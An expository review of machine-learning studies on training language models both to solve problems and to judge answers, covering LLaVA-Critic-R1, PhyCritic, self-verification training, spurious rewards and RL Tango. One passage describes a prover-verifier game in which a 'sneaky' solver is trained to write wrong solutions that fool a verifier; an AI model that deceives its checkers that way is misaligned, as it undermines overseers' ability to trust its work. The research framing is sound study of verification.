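LLaVA-Critic-R1 did not get better at judging reasoning. For the reasoning problems, Xiong and colleagues used only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, so that a judge could not succeed just by spotting the correct answer. Averaged over five criteria, LLaVA-Critic-R1 scored 53.2% on these pairs and its base model scored 55.3%. The largest fall, from 65.1% to 55.1%, was in judging which answer was more concise and efficient. The small drop in the average may be noise, since there were only 425 such judgements across all five criteria, but a model that had learned to assess arguments should have scored higher than its base model.

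Training on the same images and answers is not enough to produce the effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model to imitate GPT's explanations on the same 40,000 comparisons, its judging score rose only from 61.3 to 62.0, and its average on the solving benchmarks fell from 53.4 to 52.8. Reinforcement learning without the explanations did better on both measures. But imitating GPT's explanations may itself have hurt performance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

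The most useful missing control is a run with random preference labels, especially since other researchers have raised Qwen models' maths scores with random rewards. Training on format alone can't replace this control, because it stops changing the model once the model reliably uses the format, whereas random labels would keep changing it until training ends. If random labels produced most of the gain, the model could not have got that much from learning to judge. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the benefit remains without images, as it should if practice in judging also improves reasoning.

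The result does not depend entirely on Qwen. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct went from 47.2 to 48.4 on 20 solving benchmarks after the same critic training. More than half of that gain came from MathVision and MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. A thinking prompt alone had helped Qwen on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report no prompt-only or format-only results for Llama, so it is unclear how much of its smaller gain came from judging.

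### Solver training and judging

Transfer from solving to judging looks worse. ThinkLite, trained only to solve, averaged 57.2 on the two judging benchmarks, compared with 62.0 for its base model with a thinking prompt. Three other solvers built on the same base model also scored below it: MM-Eureka (59.8), VL-Rethinker (53.9) and Vision-R1 (32.3).

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that solver training significantly degrades judging, but the size of the effect varies a lot. MM-Eureka did slightly better than the base model on one of the two benchmarks (53.8 against 52.1) and worse on the other. Vision-R1's average is so low that poor judgement is unlikely to explain it, because the benchmarks ask which of two answers is better and random guessing should get about half right. Its developers had first trained Vision-R1 to imitate another model's reasoning, and it may often have failed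 to give a usable verdict.

A loss of judging skill could also be part of a more general loss of ability. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the base model completed 2.7% of the tasks, LLaVA-Critic-R1 completed 3.5%, and all four solvers completed none. The solvers' training did not reward them for keeping abilities that the training problems did not use, which may also have weakened their judging.

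Xiong and colleagues found a subtler change in three solvers, including MM-Eureka, that had been trained with GRPO from the same Qwen model. The solvers had become less sensitive to trade-offs between two answers, such as one being more logical and the other more concise, and tended to prefer the same answer on every criterion. A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct doesn't train a model to judge those criteria separately.

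In a co-evolution loop, a solver update can therefore damage the verifier even if the solver has not learned to exploit it. If the two models share weights, every round would have to repair that damage before the verifier could improve.

### The order and length of training

Wang and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of data, using the 40,000 comparisons and ThinkLite's 70,000 problems. They either mixed the two or used one after the other:

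| Training | Solving (22 benchmarks) | Judging (2 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None, thinking prompt | 53.68 | 62.0 |
| Critic only | 56.41 | 68.1 |
| Solver only | 56.72 | 57.2 |
| Mixed | 55.53 | 64.9 |
| Critic, then solver | 56.53 | 62.9 |
| Solver, then critic | 57.54 | 64.9 |

Solver training followed by critic training produced the best solver, which Wang and colleagues call LLaVA-Critic-R1+. The critic stage raised ThinkLite's solving score by 0.8 points and its judging score by 7.7. When critic training came first, the solver stage raised the solving score by only 0.1 points and lowered the judging score by 5.2. None of the combinations judged as well as the model trained only on judging.

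The model from the mixed run solved problems less well than either of the models trained on a single kind of data, which suggests that the two skills don't always reinforce each other. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on both roles at once gave a better solver than training on solving alone. Liu and colleagues took their judging exercises from the solver's own answers to the problems it was practising on, while Wang and colleagues used other models' answers to unrelated questions. That may explain the different results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

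These runs are the closest the study comes to a loop, but they stop after one alternation. The solver stage lowered the critic's judging score by 5.2 points. Another critic stage might have reversed that loss, with or without improving solving further. The differences in solving are also small, and Wang and colleagues report only one score for each recipe, so it is hard to know whether the 0.8-point gain would appear again if the training were repeated.

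During critic training, the model's solving and judging scores rose together for about 200 steps. The judging score then began to fluctuate, while the solving score peaked near step 350 and declined. Wang and colleagues take the shared rise as evidence that better judging directly improves solving, but a shared trend is weak evidence, as it was for Sun and colleagues' measure of uncertainty. The later divergence shows that a high judging score does not guarantee further progress in solving.

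The LLaVA-Critic-R1 paper suggests that overfitting may have caused the decline, and that the critic's feedback may no longer have suited the general tasks. The second suggestion does not fit the experiment, because the rewards came from fixed labels throughout and the model never trained on feedback from its own verdicts.

### Choosing among 128 answers

A model that can both solve and judge can also pick its own best answer. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 answer each question 128 times, then compare the answers in pairs over seven knockout rounds until one was left. When the model called a tie, they picked the winner at random.

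| Choice of answer | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 74.0 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.1 | 54.9 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 67.4 | 58.3 |
| Untrained Qwen as judge | 77.1 | 55.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 as judge | 78.9 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Any of the 128 right | 94.8 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.9 |

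Every row below the first used the same candidate answers, so this comparison isolates the effect of the verifier. Selecting among the solver's answers gained 4.4 points with the untrained judge and 9.1 with the trained judge, so critic training about doubled the generation-verification gap for this solver. Majority voting stopped improving somewhere between 16 and 64 answers, whereas the model's own judgement continued to help up to roughly 128.

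The paper's headline gain from self-selection, 13.8%, is again relative. It is the mean of the gains of LLaVA-Critic-R1 (16.5%) and LLaVA-Critic-R1+ (11.1%) over their single-attempt scores. LLaVA-Critic-R1+ had the higher single-attempt average, 57.2, but with self-selection it scored 63.5, slightly below LLaVA-Critic-R1's 64.0. So LLaVA-Critic-R1's better judging made up for its weaker solving once it could choose among many attempts.

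Many of the right answers that the last row of the table counts, but that the judge fails to pick, are probably lucky guesses. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, and a model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts. Even a model that chose the right option only 2% of the time would do so at least once on 92% of questions. The figure can be misleading, as on MathVision, where the model gets 30.6% right on a single attempt and 97.7% if one right answer in 128 attempts is enough. A perfect verifier could use those lucky guesses, but they do not show that the solver can work out the answers.

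The tournament also often eliminates right answers when they are rare. Suppose that only one of the 128 answers is right and that the judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one 68% of the time, roughly LLaVA-Critic-R1's score on the judging benchmarks. The right answer has to win seven comparisons in a row, which has about a 7% chance of happening. That is much better than the 0.8% chance of picking it at random, but the tournament would still select a wrong answer on most such questions.

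Wang and colleagues used the selected answers only as final answers. They did not train the solver on them, which would have been the next step in a loop.

### A follow-up with physical tasks

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) took that step once in *PhyCritic*. The team, which shares a member with the LLaVA-Critic-R1 team, trained the same Qwen model to judge answers about videos of robots and people handling objects. They started from 800 questions with known answers, such as what a person should do next to cook the vegetables in an oven. Seven models answered the questions, GPT-4o checked the answers against the key, and the team formed 3,258 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The outside source of truth was therefore an answer key, whereas Wang and colleagues had used general preferences for LLaVA-Critic-R1.

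Training had two stages. The model first practised answering the questions for 80 steps, then practised judging for 300. In the second stage, it had to answer each question itself before it compared the two given answers. The reward had a weight of 0.7 on the verdict, 0.2 on the model's own answer and 0.1 on format. Xiong and colleagues compared this with several simpler recipes:

| Training | Judging physical tasks | Solving physical tasks | Judging in general |
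|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Solver only, 80 steps | 53.6 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| Solver only, 380 steps | 52.7 | 63.1 | 53.0 |
| Critic only, 380 steps | 62.2 | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed, 380 steps | 66.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Solver, then critic | 68.0 | 63.9 | 57.3 |

Training on judging again improved solving, but by only 2.8 points, compared with 8.8 points for equally long training on solving. In Wang and colleagues' study, the two gains were nearly equal. Training on solving barely changed judging here, so it does not always weaken judging as it did in ThinkLite and the other solvers.

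Training the model first as a solver and then as a critic was again the best order, and it scored 0.8 points higher on solving than the same number of steps of solver training alone. But that advantage depended on the model answering each question before judging. When Xiong and colleagues removed this step, critic training raised the solving score from 61.8 after the first stage to 62.6, while further solver training raised it to 63.1.

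The model's verdicts were also much more likely to be right when its own answer was right. Some of this association would arise because easy questions are easier both to answer and to judge. It would also arise if the model judges partly by solving the problem and checking which answer matches. Critic training would then indirectly reward solving, which could explain why the skill carries over to solving even when the model's own answers aren't rewarded.

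Better judging does not always bring better solving. UnifiedReward-Think, another critic built on the same Qwen model, was trained with reinforcement learning on general preference data. It scored 73.8 on the general judging benchmark, far above PhyCritic's 57.3, but its solving score on the physical questions was 51.8, 2.5 points below the untrained model. Because its training and the judging benchmark were general while the solving questions were physical, this does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues' result. It does show that a critic's score on a judging benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will solve problems.

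Xiong and colleagues also used their critic to train a separate solver. The original Qwen model wrote eight answers to each question, and PhyCritic compared them. The solver then learned from the best and worst answers in each set through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The solver's score rose from 54.3 to 60.0. It reached only 57.5 when trained on randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong answers, so the critic's preferences seem to have given the solver useful information beyond which answers were correct.

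The critic may have had an advantage, because it had already trained on the dataset the questions came from, with the answer key, and could have remembered some of the answers it was judging. The solver also scored lower than its teacher, which scored 63.9 when it answered the questions itself. Xiong and colleagues did not retrain the critic on the improved solver's answers, and left repeated rounds to future work.

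## Does skill at solving carry over to checking, and the reverse?

LLaVA-Critic-R1 was trained as a judge on different questions from the solvers it was compared with, so the choice of questions could explain part of the difference between them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They took Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained two copies of each on the same set of about 17,000 maths problems, using GRPO for 1,000 steps. One copy was rewarded for solving the problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

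### Turning solutions into judging exercises

Each step of the judge training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems.
2. A program compares these 1,024 answers with an answer key and labels each one right or wrong.
3. The program discards malformed or overlong answers, and drops every problem that the model got wrong all eight times.
4. It picks 128 of the remaining answers, half right and half wrong, from a wide range of problems.
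5. The model judges each of these answers eight times and earns a reward for every verdict that matches the label.

The equal split in step 4 keeps the model from earning high reward by always giving the same verdict. If 85% of its early answers are wrong, a model that rejects every answer judges 85% of them correctly without checking any. The verifier in *RL Tango* came to reject every answer. Later in training, most answers are right, so accepting every answer earns more reward. With an equal split, either strategy earns only half the available reward.

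In self-verification training, the model judges its own answers, but the labels for those judgments still come from the answer key. This training therefore needs as many externally supplied correct answers as solver training does. Without the key, the model would have to train on pseudo-labels. Judge training also takes about twice as much sampling per step, because the model writes 1,024 verdicts in addition to the 1,024 answers.

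In the paper's notation, the judge receives the problem and the answer but not the reasoning. A judge told only that someone counted 6 divisors of 72, for example, has no steps to inspect. If the actual prompts followed that notation, the judge would often have no better method than to solve the problem again and compare answers. Practice in judging would then include a lot of practice in solving, as may also have happened with PhyCritic.

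### Solving after practice in judging

Chen and colleagues tested both copies on six maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each question. The table shows average accuracy and the average length of an answer in tokens:

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
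| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models never rewarded for solving problems solved about as many as models trained only to solve them. At 7B, they used about a quarter as many tokens.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better error detection, which lets the model skip pointless rechecking. But solver training may instead have made answers longer while judge training left their length unchanged. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Longer answers may also have lowered the solvers' accuracy. The 7B solver averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME 2024 with a limit of 10,240, so some of its attempts presumably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

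The model trained to judge also does slightly better than the one trained to solve on older problems, on average, but worse on newer ones. Of the six benchmarks, only AIME 2025 is newer than the models. On the other five, the 7B model trained to judge averages 43.8% and the one trained to solve 43.1%, but on AIME 2025 they score 11.7% and 18.1%. The 3B models show the same reversal, with the judge ahead by 1.5 points on the older benchmarks and behind by 1.8 on AIME 2025. This could be chance, since AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and the gap at 7B amounts to about two of them. But it would also be consistent with judge training mainly helping the model on material it had already seen.

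A bigger problem is that the main results leave out the untrained models, so they don't show whether the solver training that judge training matched had improved the model at all. For the 1.5B model, the study reports an untrained baseline in a test of majority voting on four of the benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the solver 23.4% and the judge 25.1%. By this measure, 1,000 steps of solver training added only 0.3 points, while judge training added about two. Gains on single attempts may well have been larger, because sharpening can raise single-attempt accuracy without changing the majority answer.

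### Judging after practice in solving

To test the opposite direction, Chen and colleagues had all the models judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a stronger reasoning model. The figures are the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

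The paper's main claim is that practice in judging improves solving, but practice in solving does not improve judging. Results from the two smaller models support the second half of this claim. After solving practice, the 1.5B model gained 0.4 points in judging and the 3B model lost 4.6. But the 7B model gained 4.4 points from solving practice and 5.0 from judging practice, so solving practice alone gave nearly all of the benefit. The advantage of judging practice over solving practice fell from 16.4 points at 1.5B to 10.5 at 3B and 0.7 at 7B. The difference between the two directions may be limited to small models, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the study tested nothing above 7B.

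The claim is better supported for a model's own solutions. Chen and colleagues tracked the 1.5B model during solver training and found that it got no better at judging its own answers to the problems it was practising. They also had each version of the model judge its own candidate answers and added these verdicts to the majority vote. This lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points for the solver and 0.9 for the untrained model, but raised it by 1.5 for the judge. More than half of the judge's gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more question out of 30. DeepSeek's developers have also said that models trained on final answers are poor verifiers of proofs.

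### Judging first, or taking turns

The second half of the study combines the two kinds of practice. In the judge-first recipe, the model spends 400 steps on judging and then 600 on solving. In the alternating recipe, it practises solving for a fixed number of steps, then judges the answers it has just written, and repeats this throughout the run. A mixed recipe, which Chen and colleagues took from earlier work, rewards both skills within every step. All of the runs last 1,000 steps:

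| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating between solving and judging beat solving alone at all three model sizes, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Its advantage over judging alone was less consistent, since the 3B model did just as well without any solving practice. The paper's comparison of these recipes leaves out judging alone. The judge-first recipe never beat the better of the two single-skill runs. At 1.5B, 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving did no better than judging for the whole run.

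Training on solving and judging together produced the worst 7B solver. In the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments, too, mixed training produced a worse solver than training on either skill alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the solving reward dominates in mixed training, and that separate phases give judging more influence. The two studies' tests of training order can't be compared directly, because Wang and colleagues got their best solver by training on solving first and judging second, a sequence that Chen's team did not try.

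On AIME 2025, both the 3B and the 7B model scored highest after training on solving alone. At 7B, the solving-only model scored 18.1%, the alternating model 17.7%, the judge-first model 12.5% and the mixed model 9.8%. So the overall gain from alternating at 7B comes entirely from the older benchmarks.

The alternating run contains part of a co-evolution loop. The verifier trains on the solver's latest answers, and the two roles share weights. But the solver's rewards always come from the answer key, not from the verifier's verdicts. The run can therefore show whether training in one role helps the other, but not whether a better verifier gives better rewards.

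### Gains from meaningless rewards

Qwen2.5 models can improve at maths even when the reward says nothing about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in maths, with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at 49.4%:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
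|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

If rewards assigned by coin toss can produce almost three quarters of the gain that rewards based on an answer key do, then solving may improve after judge training even if no skill in judging carried over.

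Shao and colleagues trace the coin-toss result to GRPO's clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before clipping removes the training signal for further increases, while one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common behaviors become more common. When the team disabled clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average, although single runs varied widely and some still improved.

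One of those habits, writing Python code while reasoning, is useful to Qwen2.5-Math-7B even though the model can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models, which either lack this habit or do worse when they write code, mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse.

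Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, lists contamination as a rival explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen the benchmark before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This would explain why the gains in Shao and colleagues' work largely vanished on AIME 2025. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of model family. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

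Some of the gain may also appear only because the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting scores, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Shao and colleagues found that putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without training, close to the 70.8% it reached after training with rewards decided by coin toss.

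### Which controls answer the objection

This objection does not necessarily apply to Chen's models, because they are general Instruct versions that have already been through reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that it hardly improved under random rewards, or under correct rewards in a run of about 100 steps. The lack of improvement under correct rewards makes solver training a weak baseline for this model, and is consistent with the small gain in majority voting at 1.5B.

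The gain could still be spurious even though both copies trained on the same problems with the same algorithm. If reinforcement learning on maths problems mostly strengthens behaviours the model already has, both copies should improve by about the same amount, and they roughly did.

A test of error correction provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes, and asked the models to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model or the solver, and the solver was only marginally better than the untrained model. Strengthening habits in general would not obviously favour the judge here, so judge training seems to have taught a skill that solver training did not. The result is still narrower than the claim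 that judging makes models better reasoners, since models do not usually start from mistakes planted by another model.

As with LLaVA-Critic-R1, the most useful control is missing, a run that keeps the whole pipeline but rewards verdicts at random. There is some reason to expect a gain even from that. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. The effect appeared in OLMo-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so it is not peculiar to Qwen. A prompt can apparently elicit useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce, and a request to judge a maths answer might do the same.

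Chen's study also lacks a format-only run. LLaVA-Critic-R1 included one, and it accounted for little of the gain. Chen's study tests only models from the Qwen2.5 family, and Shao and colleagues warn against relying on Qwen alone because large gains on these models may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

### Stronger solvers as verifiers

Comparing finished models avoids the problem of spurious rewards but cannot show causation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to social science. Each model solved the problems and judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

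Better solvers were generally more accurate judges, but accuracy was a poor predictor of how useful a judge was. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the verifier gain, their term for the generation-verification gap when the verifier discards the answers it rejects. The gain was largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Better solvers gained no more from judging themselves than weaker ones did, and they accepted more of their own wrong answers.

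As a solver gets stronger, it gains less from selection even if its judgement is as good as before, partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 40% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 67%, a gain of 27 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same verifier raises accuracy to 96%, a gain of only 6 points.

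Mistakes that are harder to detect might explain the higher false positive rate, which arithmetic doesn't. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers have more difficulty detecting errors by stronger solvers. As a model improves at solving, it stops making obvious mistakes, and those that remain are the ones it accepts as correct. The study also found that solving and verifying skill generally rise together, though the relationship is linear only on problems of medium difficulty. On easier problems, verifiers were better at recognising right answers but not consistently better at rejecting wrong ones.

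Lu and colleagues found a further sign of shared blind spots. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within model families and across them.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which included GRPO. Solving improved by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After post-training, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves, but became more useful as judges of other families. Solver training can improve a model's judgement of other models' work while leaving it no better, or even worse, at catching its own mistakes. The 7B solver in Chen's study could therefore improve at judging DeepSeek's solutions even if solver training does nothing for self-verification.

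Another reason strong reasoning models gain little from judging themselves, according to Lu and colleagues, is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, these phrases are weak evidence of actual checking. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer.

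The relationship also depends on the task. Verifier gains were consistently higher for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions requiring specialist or everyday knowledge, which agrees with Song and colleagues' result for trivia. For isolated facts, whether a model can recognise or state the answer seems to depend on how much exposure it has had. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the right figure where the least had been written about it. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with more still they could also state it.

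These results are discouraging for a loop in which one network plays both roles, because the verifier always judges the solver most similar to itself. A verifier from another family would share fewer of the solver's blind spots, but without shared weights, practice in judging could no longer improve solving directly. But none of the models in Lu's study had received special training to judge their own answers, and Chen's 1.5B model did get better at that with practice. Experiments that update both roles over many rounds could test whether such practice can keep the false positive rate down while the solver continues to improve.

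## Alternating training where the right answers are known

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models at OpenAI, to produce solutions that people can check. The team trained a large solver on school maths problems with known answers, prompting it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful solver was rewarded most for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier scored highly, and the sneaky solver for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. In each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mix of solutions from the original solver and all earlier rounds, then restarted the solver from its original weights, so the rounds differed only in the verifier's training data. The sneaky solver generally needed more training to fool each new verifier, and people given 45 seconds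 per solution became more accurate at judging the helpful solver's work. The helpful solver's accuracy also rose over the rounds, but stayed below that of a solver trained on correctness alone. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Later training loops are designed to improve accuracy. They keep the models' weights from one round to the next, and they switch between training the solver and training the verifier after a few updates instead of a full training run.

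### Two 7B models taking turns

The solver in *RL Tango* is the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The verifier starts out weaker at maths, but it can take in longer texts, which matters because it has to read both the problem and the whole solution. Before the loop begins, the solver learns to write its solutions in marked steps by imitating a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on 113,000 problems. The verifier gets 40 warm-up updates of reinforcement learning, so that it has learned the format and judges reasonably well before the solver depends on it. The loop then alternates between two phases, using 455,000 problems with known answers:

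1. The solver writes five solutions to each problem in a batch. The verifier marks every step of each solution correct or incorrect and gives a final verdict. The solver then updates on a combination of the step marks and the answer key. This happens three times in a row, with a new batch each time.
2. The solver writes one solution to each problem in another batch. The verifier judges each solution five times and updates once, on whether its final verdicts match the key.

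The solver's advantage for each token combines two parts:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, based on whether the final answer is right. The weight α determines how much the verifier's marks count, and starts at 0.1 in the GRPO runs. For the step advantage, the algorithm normalizes the rewards for all the steps in the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's step advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and every later one.

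Suppose the group consists of two four-step solutions, A and B, which both end in a wrong answer. The verifier faults only the last step of A, but faults everything after the first step of B. The step rewards are +0.25 and −0.25 in equal numbers, so they become +1 and −1:

| Step | A: mark | A: step advantage | B: mark | B: step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | +2 | Correct | −2 |
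| 2 | Correct | +1 | Incorrect | −3 |
| 3 | Correct | 0 | Incorrect | −2 |
| 4 | Incorrect | −1 | Incorrect | −1 |

Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this group, because both answers are wrong. With the step marks, the update makes the opening of A more likely. It makes the opening of B less likely because of the steps that followed it, even though the verifier marked both openings correct.

Dividing by the number of steps should keep the solver from gaining by writing more or fewer of them, but normalising across the group restores that incentive. If a two-step and a four-step solution are both faultless, their steps earn 0.5 and 0.25 each, and the mean is 0.33, so every step of the shorter solution is above average and every step of the longer one is below. If the verifier faults every step of both, the longer solution is favoured instead. The effect is probably small, since α is never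 more than 0.1 when the underlying algorithm is GRPO.

The verifier earns 1 if its final verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the format, which includes giving a judgement for each step. It earns nothing extra if those judgements are accurate. The hope is that reinforcement learning will improve them indirectly, because a verifier that checks each step properly should reach the right verdict more often.

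To keep the verifier from rejecting everything while most solutions are still wrong, *RL Tango* weights the verifier's advantage on each right solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of right solutions, and does the same for wrong ones. If 20% of the solutions are right, each of them counts twice as much as a wrong one, and together they carry a third of the total weight instead of a fifth. This correction is milder than the equal split of right and wrong answers that Chen and colleagues used, but it was enough to prevent the collapse.

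### Nine points more, and what they cost

After 200 solver updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained with plain GRPO:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
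| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 37.0 | 46.1 |

The paper emphasises that accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled from 10% to 20%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The average gain also depends heavily on a few problems, because the average gives the small competitions as much weight as the large benchmarks. Eleven more right answers on the 100 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 account for about 70% of that gain. Each model also had only one attempt at each problem.

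Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On MATH-500, the gain of 6.8 points means 34 more problems solved. The team also repeated the comparison with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the average rose from 37.2 to 46.7 with RLOO and from 37.1 to 46.9 with REINFORCE++. On four benchmarks outside maths, covering logic, code, common sense and tables, the GRPO version's score rose from 57.6 to 61.1.

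The GRPO baseline may be weaker than it could be. Shao and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with correct rewards and reached 78.5% on MATH-500, about four points above the baseline here, although they started from the raw model and used a different set-up. The model also improved by 21 points when they rewarded it at random, so a version of Tango with random step marks would have shown how much of the extra gain depends on accurate marks.

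A larger problem is that Tango used more computation than plain GRPO for the same number of solver updates. For each problem in a batch, GRPO writes five solutions per update. Tango writes five solutions and five checks per solver update, and one solution and five checks per verifier update. It made 200 solver updates and about 67 verifier updates, plus 40 verifier updates in the warm-up. Tango therefore sampled roughly 2.6 times as many texts as plain GRPO, not counting the computation needed to update a second model. *RL Tango* does not report a baseline with the same total computation.

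The same count undermines the paper's efficiency claim. Tango reached GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 after 60 updates instead of 200, which the paper calls a 3.3-fold improvement. But with the warm-up and the verifier's turns included, those 60 updates took about as much sampling as GRPO's 200. Tango's higher final accuracy is more interesting, though the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO would have caught up with a few hundred more updates. Tango needs extra computation only during training, since the solver answers test questions without the verifier.

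### How good the verifier became

The team tested the verifier on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which annotators have marked the errors. The score combines the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that accepts or rejects everything scores zero.

| Verifier | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
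| *RL Tango*, 7B | 43.9 | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.7 | 74.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 |

Tango's verifier has the best average among models of its size, but it leads Skywork's by less than two points. The two differ more on individual problem sets. Skywork's is much better on the easier problems but much worse on the two hardest sets, where Tango's also beats a maths model ten times its size. This pattern would be expected if practice on a solver's current attempts at difficult problems had helped Tango's verifier.

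The table can't confirm that explanation because it omits both the same verifier before the loop and a verifier trained for as long against a fixed solver. The closest comparison is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model but was trained differently. The 11-point difference therefore shows that the training procedure as a whole produced a decent verifier, but not that the solver's improvement contributed to it.

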